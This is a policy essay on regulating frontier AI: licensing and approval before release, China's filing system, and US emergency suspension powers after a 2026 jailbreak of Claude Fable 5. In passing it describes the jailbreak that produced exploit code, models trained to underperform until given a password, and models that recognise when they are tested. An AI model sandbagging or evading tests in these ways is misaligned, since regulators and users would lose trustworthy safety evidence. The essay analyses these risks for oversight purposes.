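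There are good reasons for some secrecy. An incident report may describe a flaw that other attackers could use, or reveal how a company's monitoring works. Confidentiality may also make reports franker. Pilots in the United States have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system since 1976, and its staff publish the lessons without names. That system is voluntary, so it depends more on trust than a legal duty with a $1 million penalty does. Confidentiality may still help under a legal duty, because the law can't easily force a company to be forthcoming in the reports it has to file.

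In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that have no reporting law and let officials notice when the same fault appears in several places, but it would not benefit the public.

Most of the reasons for secrecy are also temporary. Once a developer has repaired a flaw, describing it helps attackers much less, so New York could publish each report after a fixed delay, without the technical details that would still help someone do harm. Anonymised totals are a poor substitute when so few companies are covered. If the first yearly report lists one case in which a developer lost control of a model and people were hurt, readers will not know which company's products to avoid, and the companies that were not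 involved will also be under suspicion.

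## Licensing and approval before release

New York has to accept a complete registration form, whatever the developer plans to build. Licensing instead forbids an activity until an authority has examined it and given permission. The applicant has the burden of proof, so weak or missing evidence leads to a refusal. Approval regulation, which governments apply to medicines and aircraft, is a form of licensing in which the authority bases its decision on experiments on the product itself.

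American law gradually came to require approval before a drug could be sold. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how a company in 1937 sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. From 1938, companies had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly ruling its application incomplete. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove that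 the drug works.

### Developers, training runs and releases

A licence to release a model is the closest equivalent to drug approval. But by the time of release, the model may already have been stolen, or its developer may have used it internally for months. For these reasons, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest that governments might also license development, and note that a licence can apply to an activity or to a company. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, extends licensing to hardware. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

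| Licence for | What the authority examines | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, testing procedures, handling of incidents | Theft and careless internal use | A well-run company can still build a dangerous model |
| The data centre | Security and checks on customers | Theft and secret training | Nobody examines the model |
| The training run | The plan, safeguards and forecasts of ability | Training a model that the company cannot protect | Forecasts can be wrong |
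| The release | Tests of the finished model | Harm from public use | It comes too late to stop earlier theft or misuse |

Licensing developers is the most practical first step, because inspectors can check how a company guards its model weights, but nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. Release licences make sense first for dangers that tests can detect fairly directly, such as hacking.

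A badly chosen threshold can undermine any of these licences. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for the UK, would license training runs above 10²⁵ operations and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second. The data-centre threshold equals the peak speed of only about 101 H100 chips. At half utilisation, a centre that size would need more than six years to train a model that requires a training licence. The rule would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone, but it would also make it harder to spread a secret training run across several of them. ControlAI would also license applications built on approved models, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

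### The Blumenthal-Hawley proposals

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of the time. They wanted to reserve it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control, and they wanted governments to develop standards and hire experts before introducing it.

In September 2023, two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework that describes licensing, although it uses the word "register". The framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would require companies to register with an independent body if they developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents, and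 the body could audit applicants. The framework does not specify how safe a model must be, or whether each new model would need its own permission.

The senators' later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is more precise but less demanding. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, 1,000 times New York's daily penalty for failing to register.

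The programme would give each developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill includes no explicit power to block a model that does badly, so a company could release a model even after a report described a serious danger. The department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days of the law's enactment. Collecting evidence before writing the standard is sensible, but the bill should have included a way to stop an obviously dangerous release in the meantime.

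In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote after AI agents broke into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions. The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

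A power to block models differs from licensing because it lets a company go ahead unless the government intervenes. ARI (2026), a US campaign group, joined others in asking the Senate for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's own unpublished framework as licensing in all but name.

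### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* sets out a full scheme, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. An imagined Federal AI Administration makes the decisions. Suppose a company wants to build the larger example model, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and so exceeds the scheme's threshold of 10²⁶.

The company first asks for permission to train. It describes the model, the data, the timetable and the safeguards, and forecasts what partly trained versions will be able to do. For example, it might expect the halfway version to solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking challenges. A board of officials and independent experts examines the forecast and the data centre's security, then allows training to begin.

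Halfway through training, the model solves 45%. The company must revise its forecast and strengthen its security, and the board could pause the run if it would not have approved the new forecast. Meanwhile, the regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Doing this work during training avoids a long wait afterwards.

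Once training ends, the company runs the experiments and submits the results as they become available. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the experiments and may run others. Suppose the model must refuse 99% of requests to break into a network, but it refuses only 97%. The company can offer more evidence, retrain the model or ask for a narrower release. Retraining would mean repeating many of the tests, so the company asks to supply the model only to vetted security firms.

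The regulator agrees and issues a deployment card, which states who may use the model and with what safeguards. All other use is illegal, including by the company's own engineers. The company must report incidents, admit inspectors and keep testing the model as new tools appear. Eight months later, inspectors find that the company has switched off its monitoring to make the service faster. The regulator suspends the certificate, then revokes it when the company does not restore the monitoring.

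Enforcement would be difficult because the company could show the regulator one model and release another. It could also copy the approved model and use it secretly for its own research. *Certified Safe* rates such unsanctioned deployment as a "deep" challenge, meaning that overcoming it would take significant further work. The paper suggests protecting whistleblowers and developing hardware checks that identify which model a company trained.

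### How many decisions would be wrong

Suppose developers apply to release 20 models in a year, and two of the models are dangerous. The regulator's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous models (2 × 0.8), misses 0.4 and delays 1.8 safe ones (18 × 0.1). Slightly more than half of the models it flags are safe.

Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of delaying a safe one. Leaving aside the cost of the test, licensing is worthwhile if:

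1.6 × H > 1.8 × D

That holds if H is more than about 1.1 times D, which is easy to believe when the danger is a pandemic. But if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would delay about 125 safe models for each dangerous one it stopped.

The regulator could add a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the averages for the 20 models are:

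| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Refuse if either test raises an alarm | 1.92 | 0.08 | 3.42 |
| Refuse only if both raise an alarm | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Requiring a model to pass both tests puts the burden of proof on the applicant and stops nearly all the dangerous models, but it also delays almost twice as many safe ones. A dangerous model that can recognise when it is being tested might pass both, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

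Repeated applications also make it more likely that a dangerous model will be approved. A model with a 20% chance of passing the test once would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.8³). A regulator should therefore accept a new application only if the company has changed the model or its safeguards, and should count the earlier failure as evidence.

### What drug and aircraft approval can teach

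Aviation's safety record supports the case for approval regulation. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to its publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. The count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved after Boeing concealed information about one of its systems. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed another 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but the 737 MAX shows how much approval depends on honest evidence from the manufacturer.

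Aircraft regulators can also write exact requirements. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after a crash landing. Unusual aircraft get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Engineers know how a failed climb kills passengers, but no AI test score has such a well-understood connection to a catastrophe.

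Drug trials deal with uncertainty by observing thousands of patients. If none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a medicine, because each bad reaction harms one patient. The same limit would be far from enough for a model with millions of users if one successful request could help someone start an epidemic.

In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell find that FDA-style approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, and those harms can spread to people who never chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but they want governments to learn from other kinds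 of regulation and improve the tests first.

Carpenter's earlier work with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff suggests that approval can give customers confidence in products they cannot judge themselves, which may increase sales. For example, a hospital that distrusts AI companies' promises might buy a model that a competent regulator had approved. The benefit disappears if the regulator does not understand the models it approves, because the hospital would then be relying on a meaningless approval.

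AI developers could cheat on tests required before release, as Volkswagen did when it installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. According to *Certified Safe*, researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. Regulators learned of Volkswagen's software from an employee who disobeyed his supervisors, which is a good reason for any AI licensing law to protect whistleblowers.

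### China's filing system

China has something close to licensing for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

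A provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials may also test the service. If the provincial and national offices accept the filing, the service gets a number that it must display. An application that only uses a model already on file can use a simpler local registration. A "filing" is formally a notification under Chinese law, but in practice a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the authorities accept its filing.

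A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, sets out what to test. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content that threatens state power. A service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer. The limit on refusals is a good idea that other countries could copy, because without it a provider could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

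The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 accepted filings by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025, an increase of about one a day. By then, another 306 applications had gone through the simpler registration. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies released highly capable models during the same period, so a government can evidently process hundreds of services without halting its AI industry.

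China's system provides much less evidence about preventing catastrophes. Most of the 31 risks concern chatbot output, and political censorship is a large part of its purpose. Developers do not need permission to train a model. The authorities publish accepted filings but not rejected ones, so outsiders cannot estimate how often the process stops a dangerous service or delays a harmless one.

### Licensing without an agreed standard of safety

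Chinese officials could set numerical limits because they had decided which answers they wanted. There is no comparable agreement on what makes a frontier model safe. In "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argue that many regulatory proposals do not match the harms they are meant to address, and that the proposals' goals can conflict. For example, a regulator checking whether a model treats ethnic groups fairly may need personal data that privacy rules bar the company from collecting. A licensing authority would have to settle such conflicts in every decision, without a technical consensus.

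In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and closely supervise how companies meet them. Regulators would replace the principles with specific rules as they learned what works. The argument assumes that officials can judge a company's precautions better than they can write detailed rules in advance, which is plausible while safety methods are changing fast.

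Principles work better for supervising a company than for deciding whether to license it. An applicant that has to prove its model "safe" cannot know how much evidence is enough. Officials also have a reason to keep asking for more, since the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice a delay. Early licences should therefore depend on conditions that inspectors can verify, such as protection against specified kinds of theft, access for outside testers and a working way to shut the model down. A licence should certify only that the company takes these precautions.

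### Small companies and open-weight models

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. An application that costs $10 million to prepare would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. Large companies also have more lawyers to deal with vague rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing when he testified to the Senate in 2023, and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their arguments may still be right, but their involvement is a good reason to check who would benefit from each licensing condition.

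Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and a high compute threshold would exempt most of them. *Certified Safe* therefore calls the burden on small companies a "shallow" problem. That is too optimistic because, as the paper warns, the threshold will go out of date. The regulator would then have to either lower it and examine smaller companies or keep it and miss some dangerous models. Standard tests that any applicant can reuse would help more than a permanent exemption.

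Licensing requirements are harder for open-weight developers to meet. The Senate's 2025 bill treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, which is reasonable because anyone can then use the model. But an open-weight developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model, so a licence that required either would effectively ban open-weight releases. This would also hurt researchers who need to examine a model's parameters and companies that want to run a model on their own computers.

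The regulator could instead make a single, stricter decision before publication. Testers would fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as criminals could, and compare it with models that people can already download. Refusing a model that adds little danger would achieve almost nothing, but the regulator should refuse one that would give novices substantial new help with biological weapons, because it could not undo the release later. The rule would still not stop people from downloading a similar model published abroad, so it would work much better with international cooperation.

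### Slow decisions

The FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug application, after years of trials. If AI models' time horizons kept doubling every four months, as in METR's measurements, they would grow nearly sixfold during a ten-month review. By the time a company got permission, its model might be obsolete. Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a useful defensive tool from people who repair software.

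*Certified Safe* proposes saving time by preparing the requirements during training and reviewing the results as they arrive. After release, companies could usually keep a model in service while they corrected a fault, provided they told the regulator. Smith argues that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and that the regulator would need its own experts and computing power to work quickly. These measures would help with routine applications, but a model with unexpected abilities, which most needs a careful review, would still take longer.

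A deadline would put pressure on the regulator, but the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug law, while automatic refusal would punish companies for the regulator's slowness. A limited release to vetted users would be a reasonable compromise. The company could start earning money, and the regulator would get evidence from real use before deciding on a public release.

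### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to release a model could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. If the same rule applied to AI models, a licensing law could not require the applicant to prove that its model should be released.

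Supporters of licensing can reply that courts distinguish between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The Supreme Court decided in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system need not meet *Freedman*'s requirements if it applies regardless of the content of speech.

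The reply is fairly strong for a licence that depends on whether a model can break into computer networks, or on how well a company protects the model's weights. It is much weaker for a licence that depends on whether a chatbot's answers are biased or misleading, because officials would then be judging what the chatbot says. China's content tests would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. Congress could improve a licensing law's chances in court by limiting it to specific physical and cyber dangers and giving applicants a quick appeal to a judge.

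## Government powers to suspend or ban a model

A suspension power, unlike licensing, lets a company go ahead until the government orders it to stop. A ban forbids an entire type of system, regardless of the evidence about any particular one. American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft or order a recall of contaminated food, but they had no comparable law for AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models out of public use.

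### The June order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that an abandoned draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

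The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise limits only what agencies may do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws intact. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company could not sue the government for breaking the promise. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws.

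### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

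The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and objected that the government had given only verbal evidence. The company argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases, because none can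 yet prevent every jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code for one of them. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily check it by giving the same prompts to other models.

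On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is not a standard other companies could have prepared for.

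### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. But according to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

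Export law is difficult to apply to Fable because users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers, but never receive the model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's own country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under a rule Commerce issued in 2016, potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, even though the letter covered every foreign national.

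Commerce could reply that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the running version as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that particular answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but not the whole model unless Anthropic's safeguards could not stop them. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

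A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted them. The 2018 export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual review of government agencies, so courts have limited power over them. Export controls therefore let the government act quickly, but Anthropic had no clear standard to meet and no prompt hearing.

### Voluntary in name

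OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as the point when government approval became normal practice. The think tank, a frequent critic of the president, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

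An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House showed it to more than ten large companies the next day. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Since then, the argument has moved largely to Congress, where lawmakers and companies have been circulating proposals for a statutory power.

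The administration can fairly say that no general rule requires a developer to join the scheme, and the June order sets no penalty for staying out. The Fable letter responded to a specific report about one model, and the government quickly lifted its controls on Anthropic. One forced suspension and one request in the same month are weak evidence of a permanent system.

Even so, the arrangement is hardly voluntary for a company about to release a leading model. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to have a licence, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval that no law obliged it to seek. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk (quoted in 高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Companies therefore bear the main burden of licensing,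 the wait for permission, without published requirements that tell them what to prove.

The exemption for open-weight models is also misplaced. It spares developers who are usually behind the frontier, but Casper and Mindermann estimate that they are only 3 to 12 months behind. An open-weight model with the hacking ability that Mythos showed in April 2026 could therefore appear between July 2026 and April 2027. Such a model needs a review before publication more than a closed one does, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

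### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Many critics of the June suspension still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they object that no law specifies when and how it can do so. The Center for American Progress names two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address such problems.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary would have to find that the model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage.

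1. The secretary reaches a preliminary view that the risk exists, warns the developer and gives it a chance to respond or fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the secretary can skip the warning but has to explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or missing safeguards.
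3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
5. The developer can then challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

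A developer that ignored an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the information can be found somewhere other than an AI model. Anthropic's best argument in the Fable case, that rival models could do the same thing, would therefore not meet that exclusion. The company could still argue that help from any public chatbot is "publicly available" under another part of the definition, or that a few minor vulnerabilities could not cause $1 billion in damage. The second argument looks strong, at least if Anthropic described the vulnerabilities accurately.

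Winning that argument in court would have taken longer than the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, which could take up to 45 days. Until then, Anthropic's only hearing would have been before the secretary who had ordered the suspension, or an officer the secretary chose. Congress could preserve the power to act immediately and still require a judge to confirm the order within a week.

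### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic had asked for a blocking power before the government used one against it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, proposes that the government be able to "block or deter" models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. They would cover the smaller example model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, if it came from a developer that met either threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

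Anthropic's framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Developers would have to test for them, publish the results and pay for at least one independent review. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic also calls for safeguards against misuse of the power to block models, but its summary does not specify how long a block could last or who would hear an appeal.

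By October the company was showing lawmakers a narrower draft bill, according to a Politico report described in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Under the draft, suspending a model would require a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act specifies. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, so automated AI research would no longer count as a danger by itself. An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

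| | June export controls | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce decides that use by foreigners needs a licence | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Imminent risk of a catastrophe from three listed causes |
| Decision-maker | Commerce | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Duration | No fixed limit; 18 days in practice | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | None reported |
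| Evidence | No specific reasons in the letter | Preliminary view, then a written finding | An independent evaluator's assessment |
| Appeal | Limited court review | Hearing at Commerce, then court after a final order | A judge decides before the suspension |

Anthropic's proposal uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. Some critics accuse Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, which is unfair as a criticism of the number. It is more reasonable to worry that a developer is helping to write the conditions under which the government could stop it, and that its proposal has become narrower since the government stopped it.

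All the proposals also need a way to judge evidence. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would score jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find them. The Fable jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A jailbreak that worked on the first try against many targets and was already circulating online would score high on most measures. The government should use a scale like this, but its own experts should do the scoring.

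### Favouritism and secrecy

The June suspension came during a feud between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls as proof that the department had been right to stop working with it. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, because a neutral official would also take seriously a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But the government gave outsiders no way to tell whether officials had acted out of spite or because of the evidence.

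Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision had also gone through no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The Center for American Progress warns that an administration with this power could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the June order lets officials help choose the trusted partners who get early access, and nobody outside the process can see the criteria they use.

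The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, but this does not justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Secrecy about procedure also helps companies that have already seen the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, after the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

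The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring the secretary to send Congress a copy of every order within three days and to publish final orders with sensitive details removed. It would not require the secretary to publish provisional orders, however, and the Fable suspension would have been a provisional order.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's best protection against abuse, but it applies only when the government gives that reason. Commerce's June letter cited military intelligence, and a future administration could also cite a different security concern. Congress could close much of that gap by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a publicly available model out of use, whatever reason officials give. The Center for American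 Progress favours a similar approach, with disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses, and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

### Acting too late

A slow or demanding procedure can also be dangerous, because officials who wait for proof may not get it until the first attack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's argument in the June case that broad powers exist so that officials can stop a sensitive capability from spreading before anyone is harmed.

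How much evidence they should need depends on the possible loss. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer and users $10 million a day. Considering only those costs, the suspension is worthwhile if:

daily chance of a catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > $10 million

The daily chance of a $1 billion loss must be above 1% to justify suspending a model, while a daily chance of one in 10,000 is enough for a $100 billion loss. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not specify how likely the catastrophe must be, so a secretary could demand too much evidence of a possible pandemic or accept too little evidence of a costly computer failure. A good law would require less certainty when the potential loss is larger.

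Requiring the risk to be imminent could also make the government act too late. A company might be six months from finishing a model that it plainly cannot protect from thieves. The danger would be serious but perhaps not yet "impending", and by the time it was, the weights might already have been stolen. The FRONTIER Act at least covers development and internal use, so the secretary would not have to wait for a release before acting.

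The deadline for telling the government in Anthropic's October draft starts when the evaluator finishes its assessment. If an assessment took four weeks and the evaluator found a grave danger at the end of the first week, it could wait another 24 days before telling the government. The deadline should start when the evaluator first has good evidence. Asking a judge to approve the suspension would add time, though courts can hear urgent cases within hours.

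An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. An order issued after a model's weights were public would therefore not bind a foreign criminal who had downloaded a copy.

Speed also depends on whether the government has people who understand the evidence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the Fable case apparently took officials by surprise and left them improvising with laws not written for AI. He wants Congress to build expertise at the Commerce Department before a more serious crisis. This is the most useful preparation under any of the proposals, because officials who can test a reported jailbreak over a weekend have less reason to overreact or to wait.

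### Banning superintelligence

An emergency order might fail completely against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A system that had already escaped human control would have no reason to obey it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would therefore impose restrictions much earlier. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

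The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Any ban on precursors is likely to have this problem. A precursor is useful as a warning only if it appears well before superintelligence, and today's models already do many things that might count as precursors, such as solving famous mathematical problems and working for hours without supervision. A broad definition would therefore prohibit useful products, while a narrow one might not apply until it was too late.

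Supporters could accept a ban that reaches some existing systems, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But a pause on new development is much easier to defend than making a hospital's current software illegal. The bill could let people keep using existing models while forbidding developers to make them more capable.

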